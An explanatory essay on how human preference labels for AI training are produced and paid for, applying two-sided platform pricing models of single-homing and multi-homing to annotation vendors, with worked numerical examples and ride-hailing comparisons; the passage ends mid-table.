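# Single-homing and multi-homing among crowdwork platforms, and the pay and quality of human preference labels

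## How preference labels are produced, sold and paid for

Companies that build AI models, called labs here, pay people to judge what the models produce. The model behind a chatbot first learns from a large amount of text, which teaches it to write fluently but teaches it little about which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Labs therefore collect human judgments and train the model on them. A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person prefers, and the person who gives it is an annotator. Labs employ few annotators directly. They mostly buy annotators' hours or finished labels from vendors, which are companies that recruit annotators.

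Labs and annotators can each work with one vendor or several. Economists have models of platforms (businesses that earn money by connecting two groups) in which prices depend heavily on which group uses several platforms. For preference labels, this raises the questions of whether annotators earn more or less when they or the labs use several vendors at once, and whether they judge more or less carefully.

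### One comparison from start to finish

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a bowl full of wonders. The other rhymed loosely and joked about a three-second memory. There is no answer key for comparing the two poems, so a person has to choose between them.

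Before anyone can state a preference, the lab has to generate the responses to be compared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, puts a typical collection at 50,000 to 100,000 prompts (the requests a user might type), with four to eight responses to each. A choice between two nearly identical responses provides almost no information, so the guide recommends drawing them from several models and at several randomness settings. The lab and vendor also agree on written instructions about what counts as better, which outsiders seldom see. Lambert notes that one of the first public examples was a document of several pages, released by OpenAI in 2022, on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

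The annotator then reads both responses and chooses. Some labs ask only which response is better. Others use a graded scale, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which has no tie, so the annotator must favor one response. Almost everyone converts the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to Lambert, so strong and weak preferences often end up as the same record.

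Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write that record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and Z is 1 if the annotator preferred the first and 0 otherwise. The usual assumption is that Z is one draw from the whole population. If 60 per cent of people would prefer the first poem, a careful annotator produces a 1 with probability 0.6. Two careful annotators can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. A buyer cannot tell from one record whether the annotator was careful or tossed a coin, because both would leave a record of the same form.

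One way to check the quality of labels is to test people before they start. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model trained on preference labels to score computer-generated images, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Applicants then had to match the resulting answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs (80 per cent) drawn from that set. The artists agreed with one another at a rate of 80 per cent too. Another method is to hide gold questions, tasks with a known answer, among the ordinary ones. Scale AI, a vendor, did this in 2019 when it collected labels for OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. According to a *Case Study* of the project, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, which left no time for the usual duplicate judgements. Scale AI therefore built a system in which trusted labellers produced the hidden questions.

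Where time allows, several people judge the same pair. The *HPSv3* team had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and trained the model only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70 per cent agreement. A 2–1 split is only 67 per cent agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If 60 per cent of people prefer one response to the other, three careful annotators will all choose the same response only 28 per cent of the time. The rule therefore removes most close pairs as well as some careless labels.

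The vendor delivers the labels in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which the two parties use the early batches to narrow down goals and method and throw much of that work away. The 2026 guide prices a human comparison at $2 to $5. At that rate the contract would buy 100,000 to 250,000 comparisons, including any that are thrown away.

Once the lab has its labels, it can use them in two ways. It can train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted chance that people prefer the first response:

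exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will choose the first, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The lab can then score any number of new responses without asking a person, and adjust the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation is an alternative that skips the reward model and uses the same pairs to adjust the language model directly, making the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

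Labels from many annotators go into one model, so the finished model's performance is, as Liu and colleagues point out, a delayed and noisy sign of any one annotator's effort. A lab that finds its chatbot giving poor answers has no practical way to trace the fault to an annotator who stopped reading the responses before labelling them.

### The work in 2026

Workers who produce preference labels now do more than choose between two answers. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on professionals who train AI, a copywriter under the pseudonym Katya describes joining a project run by the vendor Mercor. Several hundred people were inventing requests that a user might make, writing the ideal response to each, and then listing in detail the criteria that made it ideal, known as a rubric. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. A rubric for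 a letter disputing a parking fine might require the correct deadline, a polite tone and no invented case law, with each item marked separately.

The article attributes the change to the limits of training on people's ratings, which made chatbots good at sounding clever but left them unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs, and a model can learn from its own failures. Advertising copy and financial analysis have no such test, so labs began paying professionals to write one. This has raised the top of the pay range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Workers still do the older kind of task as well. Two days after Katya started, the rubric project stopped, and Mercor later moved her to grading chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed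 instructions.

AI models also supply some of the feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and that of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that AI judges are ten times cheaper than people and agree with them 85 to 90 per cent of the time. The two estimates of the price gap differ by at least a factor of ten, but either gap is a strong reason to use people sparingly.

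*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to combine human and machine labels. People label a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those choices label a much larger "silver" set. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels, test it against the gold ones, and send out for labelling more comparisons of the kinds it judges badly. After several rounds, the process continues without people. A careless label in the gold set can do more damage than one among half a million ordinary labels, because it affects both the machine labels and the test used to check them.

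Software can compare some pairs of responses without a human judge, for example when only one gives the correct answer to a mathematics problem or follows an instruction to use only lower-case letters. As labs automate these comparisons, people are increasingly left with the ones where it is hardest to verify that they judged carefully.

### Who sets the price

The lab pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the annotator. Vendors differ in who sets the annotator's share and in what they sell the lab.

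In an open marketplace, the buyer posts a task and sets the pay, and the vendor adds a fee. Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, was the original example. Buyers typically offered a few cents for a small job and paid only once they had accepted the work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The basic fee was 20 per cent of the worker's reward (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Pricing*). Much of the research on crowdwork comes from this one marketplace, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026).

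Prolific charges companies a fee of 42.857 per cent on top of what they pay annotators. Under its *What is your pricing?*, a company that wants to pay annotators $70 spends $100, and the annotators receive the whole $70. Buyers must offer at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12. Buyers can reject work that shows negligence, such as failed attention checks.

A managed vendor sets annotators' pay itself and sells the lab a finished product or a ready team. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers independent contractors $50 to $60 an hour to write questions, answers and evaluation materials for 10 to 20 hours a week. It describes the customer only as "a leading AI lab" and does not give the price the lab pays, so applicants cannot work out the vendor's margin, whereas anyone can on Prolific. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation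 and micro1 in the same class of middlemen.

The third kind of vendor is an outsourcing firm, whose employees work for a client. Margarida Silva's investigation for the research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, gives two recent cases. GlobalLogic's workers in the United States improved Google's Gemini models, and staff at Covalen's Dublin offices do work for Meta that includes AI training. The Covalen workers went on strike in January 2026 over union recognition, pay, leave and redundancy terms. Such collective bargaining is much harder for contractors who never meet.

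These categories fit contracts better than companies, because one company can fall into more than one category. Prolific also sells a managed service, priced by the project, to customers who would rather not run the work themselves. Silva places Appen among the outsourcing firms, yet Appen relies on "contributors" as well as direct employees. The form of payment varies too. Crowdwork platforms often pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result, which rewards workers for speed as long as the client doesn't notice a drop in quality. An hourly rate removes that incentive but gives workers a reason to stretch their hours, and Katya had to install monitoring software before she could begin.

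### Single-homing and multi-homing

An annotator or lab that uses only one vendor during a given period is single-homing, and one that uses two or more is multi-homing. In a hypothetical market with two vendors, A and B, and two labs, P and Q, annotators Ana and Ben work only through A, while Carla and Dev work only through B. Each annotator can work 20 hours a week. Lab P buys only from A and wants 60 hours of comparisons a week, but Ana and Ben can supply only 40.

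Suppose Carla now joins A as well and gives it her 20 hours. Lab P gets its full 60. Carla joined for her own reasons, and the lab gained from a decision in which it had no part. Economists call this a cross-side externality, the gain or loss that one more participant on one side of a platform causes to participants on the other. It works in the opposite direction as well. If lab Q starts buying from A, Ana has something to do in a week when P pauses its project. The effect can also be a loss, as when a careless annotator joins A and lab P receives worse labels without being able to say whose they are. (Carla's arrival may also cost Ana some hours, but Ana is on the same side of the market, so that is ordinary competition.)

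Each side can single-home or multi-home, which gives four regimes.

| Annotators | Labs | Who reaches whom in the example | What a vendor alone controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-home | Single-home | P reaches Ana and Ben through A; Q reaches Carla and Dev through B | Access to its own annotators and to its own lab |
| Single-home | Multi-home | P and Q each buy from both vendors and reach all four annotators | Access to its own annotators |
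| Multi-home | Single-home | All four annotators join both vendors; P's work comes only through A, Q's only through B | Access to its own lab's work |
| Multi-home | Multi-home | Either lab can reach any annotator through either vendor | Nothing |

The two middle rows show competitive bottlenecks. In the second row, a lab can reach Ana only through vendor A, even if it also uses other vendors. In the third, Ana can get work from lab P only through A.

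The largest buyers multi-home. Silva found Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia using at least 30 intermediaries between them, and each keeps several contracts running. A single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Smaller labs may have less choice. According to Lambert, vendors are short of supply and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names. Using a second vendor would presumably also mean paying for a second round of discarded early batches. For the big labs, the open question is whether annotators single-home or multi-home, which determines whether the second row or the fourth applies.

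Multi-homing among annotators is hard to establish, because a person may hold accounts with five vendors and have work from only one. Prolific reports more than 200,000 active participants and over a million people on its waiting list, so some annotators who single-home elsewhere have probably tried to join another platform. A part-time contract that the vendor can end early, like the one in Mercor's listing, gives annotators both the time and a reason to look for a second source of work.

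Annotators may not know which lab they are working for. Katya's managers, for example, referred to the lab only as "the client". An annotator who signs up with two vendors to avoid depending on one buyer may therefore be working for the same lab through both. Similarly, if a lab sends the same comparisons to two vendors to get independent opinions, some of the second opinions may come from the people who gave the first.

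## Pricing models: which side uses one platform, and what that does to pay

Economists developed their models of platform competition with businesses such as supermarkets and advertising media in mind. In *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Armstrong (2005) attributed the prices of such platforms to three factors: how much each group gains from the other's presence, whether the platform charges for joining or for each transaction, and whether a group's members join one platform or all of them. A vendor of preference labels pays its annotators instead of charging them. The models can still cover this case if a wage counts as a negative fee, so that an annotator with a fee of −20 receives 20.

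### When everyone uses one vendor

The model has two equally good vendors, A and B. Some annotators prefer A, perhaps because it has more work in their field, and others prefer B. The model places annotators evenly along a line, called a Hotelling line, with A at one end and B at the other. The farther an annotator is from a vendor, the less they like working for it. Labs have their own line. Each group has a total size of 1, so the numbers of annotators and labs are shares of their groups.

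| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, f₂ | A vendor's cost of handling one annotator, one lab | 2, 5 |
| t₁, t₂ | Differentiation: what it costs an annotator, or a lab, to use a vendor at the far end of the line | 8, 40 |
| a₁ | What an annotator gains from access to all the labs, apart from pay (steadier or more varied work) | 2 |
| a₂ | What one annotator is worth to all the labs together | 30 |
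| r₁, r₂ | The stand-alone value of joining, before pay, fees or any gain from the other side; negative for annotators, because work is a burden | −4, 59 |
| n₁, n₂ | The share of annotators, and of labs, that join a given vendor | Worked out below |
| p₁, p₂ | The fee a vendor charges an annotator, a lab | Worked out below |
| w | An annotator's pay, equal to −p₁ | Worked out below |

An annotator at distance x from vendor A gets r₁ + a₁n₂ + w − t₁x by joining it. A lab at distance y gets r₂ + a₂n₁ − p₂ − t₂y.

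Suppose both vendors pay the same wage, and A then raises its wage by a small amount d. Annotators near the middle of the line switch to A. The number who switch, m, is d/(2t₁), where the 2 appears because each step away from A is also a step towards B. A now has m more annotators and B has m fewer, so A's advantage to a lab grows by 2a₂m. A can raise its fee to labs by that much without losing any of them. Since A serves half the labs, it collects an extra a₂m.

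Against this, A pays w + f₁ for each newcomer and an extra d to each of the annotators it already had, who are half the total. It stops raising pay when the gain equals the cost:

a₂m = (w + f₁)m + d/2

Since d = 2t₁m, the last term equals t₁m. Dividing by m gives

w = a₂ − f₁ − t₁, or, written as a fee, p₁ = f₁ + t₁ − a₂

The fee a vendor charges an annotator equals the cost of handling the annotator, plus the differentiation between vendors, minus the benefit the annotator brings to labs. In the example, the fee is negative, so the vendor pays the annotator 30 − 2 − 8 = 20.

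The t₁ term measures monopsony power, which is a buyer's ability to pay less without losing most of its workers. If t₁ rises from 8 to 12 because annotators care more about which vendor they work for, pay falls from 20 to 16. If t₁ rises to 16, pay falls to 12. The annotators are worth as much to labs as before, but a vendor that pays a little less now loses fewer of them. Labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in work supplied to one buyer when its pay changes by one per cent, equals w/t₁ here, so it falls from 2.5 when t₁ is 8 to 0.75 when t₁ is 16.

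Pay is 20, more than the 15 an annotator is worth to the half of the labs that A serves, because an annotator who joins A also leaves B. A's labs gain 15 and B's labs lose 15, and both changes help A compete for labs. Part of an annotator's pay is therefore a reward for staying off B.

The vendors can share the market in this way only if the two groups do not attract each other too strongly. Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, give the condition as

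4t₁t₂ > (a₁ + a₂)²

When a₁ is 2, the right-hand side is 1,024, so t₂ must be more than 32. Setting t₂ to 40 makes the left-hand side 1,280. In a still more extreme case, when a₁a₂ is greater than t₁t₂, the market tips and everyone ends up with one vendor.

By the same reasoning, labs pay p₂ = f₂ + t₂ − a₁, which is 43 in the example, and each vendor makes a profit of 8. The vendor's annotators are worth only 15 to a lab, so the rest of the price must pay for other things, such as software, project management or quality checks. If r₂ were below 48, the labs in the middle of the line would not buy from any vendor. The generous wage in this example depends on labs having strong preferences between vendors and good reasons, apart from the annotators, to use a vendor at all.

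In practice there are more than two vendors, and they differ greatly in size. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz and Sato, 2025) extends the single-homing model to several unequal platforms. The rest of this comparison uses the two-vendor version because it is easier to work through by hand.

### When labs use several vendors

In the usual account of a competitive bottleneck, annotators benefit. Labs can reach Ana only through vendor A, so A can charge them a monopoly price for access to her. But A and B compete for annotators, so they pass much of that money on to people like Ana. Germany's competition authority repeated this argument in a 2016 report on platforms.

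Belleflamme and Peitz checked it by solving the model with one side single-homing and then with that side free to multi-home, and comparing the two. They write about buyers and sellers, but the formulas work for any two groups. If labs can multi-home, each lab decides about each vendor separately and joins whenever the benefit exceeds the fee. The share that joins a given vendor is

n₂ = (a₁ + a₂ + 2(r₂ − f₂)) / (4t₂)

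In the example this is 140/160, or 0.875. Three-quarters of labs use both vendors and the rest use one. Rearranged as a wage, the fee on the single-homing side becomes

w = a₂(n₂ + a₁/(2t₂)) − f₁ − t₁

This gives 30 × 0.9 − 10 = 17, so pay has fallen by 3 even though vendors still compete for annotators.

An annotator at A is now worth 26.25 to A's labs, up from 15, because more labs are there. But taking an annotator away from B no longer helps A to win labs, because a lab that can use both vendors does not have to choose between them. The first change outweighs the second, raising pay above 20, only if n₂ is greater than 1 − a₁/(2t₂), which here means that more than 97.5 per cent of labs join each vendor. The small term a₁/(2t₂) arises because B loses a few labs when it loses annotators, which makes it a little less attractive to the annotators who remain.

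Silva found that the largest labs multi-home, but they don't necessarily use nearly every vendor, and smaller labs may use only one. Under these formulas, labs could easily multi-home too little to raise anyone's pay.

The fee to labs also falls, from 43 to 39. Belleflamme and Peitz show that when one side starts to multi-home, the fees on the two sides always move in opposite directions. Annotators' pay is a negative fee, so it rises or falls with labs' fees. The model would not fit a market in which labs paid more and annotators earned less with nothing else changed.

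Surprisingly, a vendor with a monopoly over access to its annotators would charge labs less than a vendor that has to compete for labs. *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (Belleflamme, 2020) explains this by how customers respond to a price cut. A single-homing lab chooses a vendor only if its offer beats the rival's, which gets better the closer the lab is to the rival, whereas a multi-homing lab joins any vendor whose service is worth the fee. In the model, the same fee cut therefore brings in twice as many labs when they multi-home, which makes cutting fees more attractive.

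The simplest example is a market where neither side benefits from the other. Suppose a service costs nothing to provide, its stand-alone value is 18 and t is 10. If customers single-home, two competing platforms charge t, which is 10. If customers can multi-home, each platform charges the monopoly price of half the stand-alone value, which is 9. When the other side values each extra customer, a second effect pushes the price up. A single-homing customer is worth more to a platform than a multi-homing one because the rival loses them, so platforms have less reason to discount for multi-homers. Multi-homing can therefore lower or raise the price, depending on which effect is larger.

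Personal computers are an example of cheap access for the multi-homing side. Most people use one operating system, and most developers write for several. Belleflamme and Peitz, citing Evans and Schmalensee, point out that operating-system companies charge developers little or nothing for access and make their money from users. The usual account would predict that developers pay heavily, because they are the side that multi-homes.

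### When annotators use several vendors

In the reverse bottleneck, labs single-home and annotators can multi-home. Vendors compete for labs, each of which brings work that annotators can find nowhere else. An annotator can join both vendors, so neither vendor has to outbid the other. It only has to make joining worthwhile. The share of annotators who join a given vendor, and what it pays them, are

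n₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + 2(r₁ − f₁)) / (4t₁)

w = (a₂ − a₁)/4 − (r₁ + f₁)/2

In the example, n₁ is 20/32, or 0.625, and pay is 7 + 1 = 8, compared with 20 when everyone single-homes. The last annotator to join A receives 8 in pay and 1 from access to half the labs, but loses 4 to effort and 5 to distance, for a net gain of zero. Annotators closer to A gain more. A quarter of annotators work for both vendors, doing twice the work for 16 in total.

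The table compares the three cases. "Net gain" is what a whole group has left after pay, fees, effort and distance.

| | Everyone single-homes | Labs can multi-home | Annotators can multi-home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from each vendor | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Lab's fee to each vendor | 43 | 39 | 40 |
| Annotators' net gain | 15 | 12.75 | 3.1 |
| Labs' net gain | 21 | 30.6 | 27.75 |
| Profit of each vendor | 8 | 20.25 | 11.25 |

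Belleflamme and Peitz show that the side allowed to multi-home can gain from it, contrary to the usual view. That side always gains if its own differentiation is more than twice the benefit that each of its members brings to the other side. For labs, the condition is t₂ > 2a₁. In the example, t₂ is 40 and 2a₁ is 4, and labs do gain when they can multi-home.

For annotators the same condition is t₁ > 2a₂, and it cannot hold in a market where vendors pay them. Their formulas for the two regimes imply that annotators gain from multi-homing only if

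t₁((1 − n₁)² + ¼) > a₂/2

Between half and all of the annotators join each vendor, so the bracket is between a quarter and a half, and the inequality requires t₁ to be greater than a₂. But if t₁ is greater than a₂, the single-homing wage, a₂ − f₁ − t₁, is negative. Annotators who would gain from multi-homing in this model are people who were previously paying to work. Anyone who was earning a positive wage loses. (Belleflamme and Peitz limit their analysis to users whose stand-alone value is higher than the cost of serving them. That is not true of annotators, but the formulas still hold as long as n₁ stays between a half and one.)

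Belleflamme and Peitz also prove that whenever the single-homing side would prefer the other side to single-home as well, the platforms and the other side both prefer that the other side multi-home. In the middle column of the table, for example, annotators lose when labs multi-home, while labs and vendors gain. In other cases everyone gains from multi-homing. In one of their numerical examples, the single-homing side values the other side at 40, the multi-homing side values the single-homing side at 10, and differentiation on the multi-homing side is 85. All three parties prefer multi-homing when the stand-alone value of the multi-homing side, less cost, is 85. When that figure is 83, the platforms would do slightly better by forbidding multi-homing, which would hurt both groups of users.

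### When both sides use several vendors

Armstrong's framework leaves out the case where both sides multi-home because, if every lab uses every vendor, an annotator can reach every lab by joining one vendor. That argument fails if only some labs and some annotators multi-home, which seems closer to the market for preference labels.

Bakos and Halaburda (2020) give a numerical example of the case in *Platform Competition with Multi-Homing on Both Sides*. With annotators and labs as the two sides, access to all the labs is worth 0.6 to an annotator, and access to all the annotators is worth 1.5 to a lab. Differentiation is 1.4 for annotators and 1.6 for labs, the stand-alone value of joining is 1.6 for both, and serving either side costs nothing.

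| | Fee to an annotator | Fee to a lab | Profit of each vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone single-homes | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Labs can multi-home | −0.12 | 1.025 | 0.79 |
| Both can multi-home | +0.65 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

The vendor pays annotators in the first two rows and charges them in the third. It would charge them for any values at which some members of each side multi-home and others do not.

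Suppose Carla works for B and is thinking of joining A as well. Lab P also uses B and is also thinking of adding A. Carla's decision makes no difference to P, which can already reach her through B. P has a reason to add A only if A has annotators P can't reach through B, and how many there are depends on what B pays. When A pays more, it attracts people like Carla but gets nothing for them from labs like P, so it has no reason to spend lab fees on annotators' pay.

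In the example with a₂ = 30, this reasoning implies that there would be no market. The work costs an annotator 4 and access to labs is worth at most 2, so nobody would join without pay, and no vendor would gain by paying. But vendors do pay annotators, including some who have accounts elsewhere, so at least one assumption must be wrong for this market.

One candidate is Bakos and Halaburda's assumption of "no double counting", that a lab gains nothing from reaching the same annotator through a second vendor. If a second route has some value, vendors again have a reason to pay, and the reason grows with that value. For preference labels, the value depends on what the lab needs. A lab that wants independent opinions on each pair, as in *HPSv3*, gains nothing from getting the same person's opinion twice, but a lab that wants volume can gain, because an annotator who works a few hours for vendor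 A and a few more for vendor B produces more labels than one who works only for A.

Research on media companies offers a way to price the second route. Anderson, Foros and Kind (2018) model media platforms that charge both their audience and advertisers in *The importance of consumer multi-homing (joint purchases) for market performance*. A channel can charge an advertiser the full value of reaching someone who watches only that channel. If the person watches two, each channel can charge only the incremental value, which is what a second showing of the advertisement adds. They cite an estimate that an exclusive reader of an American magazine is worth twice as much as a shared one.

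If the same ratio held for annotators, an annotator whom labs could reach through both vendors would be worth 15 to each vendor instead of 30. In Anderson and colleagues' model, the platform passes half of any increase in a shared viewer's value on to the viewer, because it weighs its margin on each person against the number who join. If we ignore the small value that annotators put on access to labs, the same rule gives pay of ½ × (15 − 2 + 4), or 8.5, in the example, which is close to the figure when annotators multi-home and labs do not. The magazine ratio is only a placeholder, since nobody has measured the equivalent for preference labels in these models.

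Anderson and colleagues also predict the effects of new competitors and mergers. A new platform lowers what the audience pays if the audience single-homes, and lowers advertisers' prices if part of the audience multi-homes. In each case, the other side's prices do not change. In the annotation market, a new vendor should therefore raise pay if annotators single-home, but if many of them already work for several vendors, it should lower labs' fees and leave pay unchanged. A merger of two vendors that share many annotators should also leave pay unchanged, but raise the fees labs pay for the shared annotators.

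Teh, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach a related result in *Multihoming and Oligopolistic Platform Competition* for platforms that charge for transactions. A new platform always reduces the total of the fees on the two sides, but which side the change favors depends on whether most buyers single-home or multi-home. Knowing that more vendors have entered the market is therefore not enough to predict what happens to pay.

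### Vendors that buy labour and resell it

All of these models treat the vendor as a place where annotators and labs meet. In *Multi-Sided Platforms*, Hagiu and Wright (2015) require both sides to be affiliated with a platform, meaning that they make some investment specific to it. The platform must also let the two sides interact directly, meaning that they keep control of the important terms, such as the price and the nature of the service.

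Most vendors meet the affiliation criterion, since annotators take entry tests and labs pay for early batches that they throw away. Direct interaction is less common. Prolific allows it by letting buyers choose the task and set the pay, but managed vendors and outsourcing firms make those decisions themselves.

In *Marketplace or Reseller?*, Hagiu and Wright (2014) distinguish a reseller from a marketplace by who has the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open. A reseller pays its supplier an agreed price per unit, takes over those decisions and sets its own price to the buyer. A managed vendor does much the same with an annotator's hours. Hagiu and Wright would call a company that sells professional services in this way vertically integrated rather than a reseller, because nobody can buy a consultation or a haircut and then resell it. The effect on pay is similar either way,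 since one company sets both the price it pays and the price it charges.

The distinction is a matter of degree. Hagiu and Wright contrast Elance-oDesk, where freelancers had almost complete freedom over terms, with the Gerson Lehrman Group, which connected companies with independent experts but kept considerable control of the contracts. A vendor that recruits lawyers and doctors to write rubrics seems closer to the Gerson Lehrman Group. Hagiu and Wright also see a drawback to taking control, because professionals who keep what they earn have more reason to put in effort that nobody can observe. That effort matters for preference labels because their quality is hard to check.

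Some of the predictions about pay survive the change from platform to reseller. Suppose a vendor can resell an annotator's work for s. If it raises pay by d, it attracts d/(2t₁) more annotators, earns s − w − f₁ on each and pays d more to the half it already had. The balance is

w = s − f₁ − t₁

This has the same form as Armstrong's result, with resale revenue in place of the benefit to labs. If s is 30, pay is again 20, and it still falls by one for every unit that t₁ rises. So the prediction that annotators earn less when they find it harder to change vendors holds even if the vendor is not a platform.

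The predictions about multi-homing are much less secure. In the platform models, an annotator who joins a vendor deals with every lab there, and the value of her joining is the sum of her value to each lab. That is reasonable for an advertisement that thousands of people see, or for a ready-made set of labels that a vendor sells to several labs. It is wrong for custom work, because lab Q cannot buy an hour that Ana spends on lab P's comparisons. More labs at her vendor make it more likely that one of them needs her, and may raise the price of her hour, but only one lab can use that hour.

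Limited hours can also reverse the prediction for annotators who multi-home. Their pay fell to 8 because Belleflamme and Peitz assume that joining one platform has no effect on the decision to join the other. That assumption fits an annotator who wants 20 hours a week and gets 10 from A, so vendor B only has to offer more than her idle time is worth. If each vendor could fill all 20 hours, B would have to outbid A for every one of them, because she can sell each hour only once. Her hours would then single-home, even though she has accounts with both vendors.

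In that situation, multi-homing makes it easier to move work from one vendor to the other, which amounts to a lower t₁. If having both accounts cut t₁ from 8 to 3, the reseller formula would give pay of 25 instead of 20. Whether multi-homing raises or lowers an annotator's pay therefore depends largely on whether they spend much of their time waiting for work, which the pricing models leave out.

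The models also assume that each additional annotator is worth as much to labs as the last. This may be roughly true of specialists, since Lambert describes vendors as short of supply. But Prolific has a long waiting list, and a vendor in that position doesn't need to attract more general annotators. It will pay close to the least that people will accept, or to whatever minimum it has set, regardless of who multi-homes.

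A last difficulty is that labs and annotators often cannot see each other's prices. Armstrong's wage includes a reward for helping the vendor win labs, but the vendor benefits from paying it only if labs respond to higher pay. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, notes that when users cannot see what a platform charges the other side, the platform has an incentive to raise that charge higher than is good even for itself. For a vendor, that means paying annotators too little. The vendor saves money immediately, while labs find out later, if at all, that it has fewer or worse annotators. This is less of a problem in an open marketplace where buyers set the pay themselves than with a managed vendor whose rates the lab never sees.

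### Predicted pay in the four regimes

In the table, pay is what an annotator receives from each vendor, and the figures in brackets are for the running example. The last column applies to vendors that resell hours, where the values of an hour to different labs cannot be added together.

| Annotators | Labs | Pay if the vendor is a platform | Assumption this needs | Pay if the vendor resells hours |
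|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-home | Single-home | a₂ − f₁ − t₁ (20) | Labs notice when a vendor gains annotators from its rival, and pay more for it | s − f₁ − t₁; lower when changing vendors is harder |
| Single-home | Multi-home | a₂(n₂ + a₁/(2t₂)) − f₁ − t₁ (17; above 20 only if over 97.5 per cent of labs join each vendor) | One annotator can serve every lab at the vendor, and the value adds up | s − f₁ − t₁; higher if labs will pay more for annotators they can reach only through that vendor |
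| Multi-home | Single-home | (a₂ − a₁)/4 − (r₁ + f₁)/2 (8) | Work for one vendor takes no time away from work for the other | Higher than with single-homing if annotators' hours are full; lower if they have idle time |
| Multi-home | Multi-home | Nothing if a second route to the same annotator is worthless to labs; about 8.5 if it is worth half as much as the first | Labs and annotators who are deciding whether to add a vendor can already reach each other through the other one | As in the row above, but s falls if labs can buy the same people's work from either vendor |

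## Models and ride-hailing records of workers who switch between platforms

Annotators earn their hourly rate only when there is work. Someone who earns $20 an hour for labelling but spends half of a ten-hour day waiting for tasks makes $100, or $10 an hour. The fee models leave out this waiting time, which a worker could fill with tasks from a second vendor. Economists who study ride-hailing examine waiting more closely, since a driver without a passenger usually earns nothing, and they can compare their models with trip records.

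### How a second platform fills the gaps

Suppose vendors A and B have 50 annotators each. Each hour, each vendor has a 50 per cent chance, independently of the other, of having exactly enough work for its 50 annotators; otherwise it has none. Every annotator is therefore busy half the time and earns an average of $10 an hour. If Ana, who works for A, also joins B, she finds work in nearly three hours out of four, and her average pay rises to almost $15. B's annotators lose a little, because 51 people now compete for 50 places when only B has work. If everyone copies Ana, each annotator is again busy half the time on average, because the total amount of work has not changed.

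The outcome is different if each vendor, when it has work, has enough for 100 people. When annotators single-home, half of that work goes undone, sometimes while the other vendor's annotators are idle. If all 100 people use both vendors, they are busy whenever either has work, which is 75 per cent of the time. Annotators then earn 50 per cent more, and labs get 50 per cent more labels. Multi-homing therefore raises total earnings only where work was going undone because too few annotators used the vendor that had it.

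Both effects appear in the model in *The Impact of Multi-homing in a Ride-Hailing Market* (Loginova, Wang and Liu, 2020). The model leaves out prices and the entry of new drivers, so drivers and riders care only about the time between a request and the pickup. Two platforms with separate drivers and riders do worse than one large platform, because the driver nearest to a rider may be on the other app. Multi-homing by either drivers or riders reduces this loss. But drivers who use both apps may gain at the expense of drivers who use one, whereas riders who use both also benefit other riders.

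Bryan and Gans (2019), in *A Theory of Multihoming in Rideshare Competition*, look at waiting from the platform's side. A platform wants some drivers to be idle so that its riders wait less, and it has to pay enough to keep those drivers on the road. When drivers and riders both use two apps, the rival's riders can take the idle drivers, so each platform has less reason to pay for them. Drivers then spend less time waiting, partly because platforms no longer pay them to wait. The equivalent in annotation would be a vendor that pays a trained team to stand by between projects and then finds the team working for a competitor.

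### Why pay can fall when everyone does it

In the example with Ana, the rate for an hour's work stayed at $20. Bernstein, DeCroix and Keskin (2021), in *Competition between Two-Sided Platforms under Demand and Supply Congestion Effects*, also let the rate change. In their model, a driver receives the fare minus a fixed commission, and hourly earnings are that amount multiplied by the share of time the driver is busy. Riders dislike high fares and the longer waits when most drivers are busy.

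The formulas below apply when all potential riders take a ride and single-homing drivers have some idle time. The number of riders is λ, and γ measures how much riders mind congestion. In the example, λ is 0.04, γ is 0.32, and one unit of money is $500.

| | All drivers single-home | All drivers multi-home |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per busy hour | √(λγ/2), or $40 | λ/2, or $10 |
| Share of time busy | (λ/2γ)^¼, or 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
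| Pay per hour on the road | $20 | $10 |

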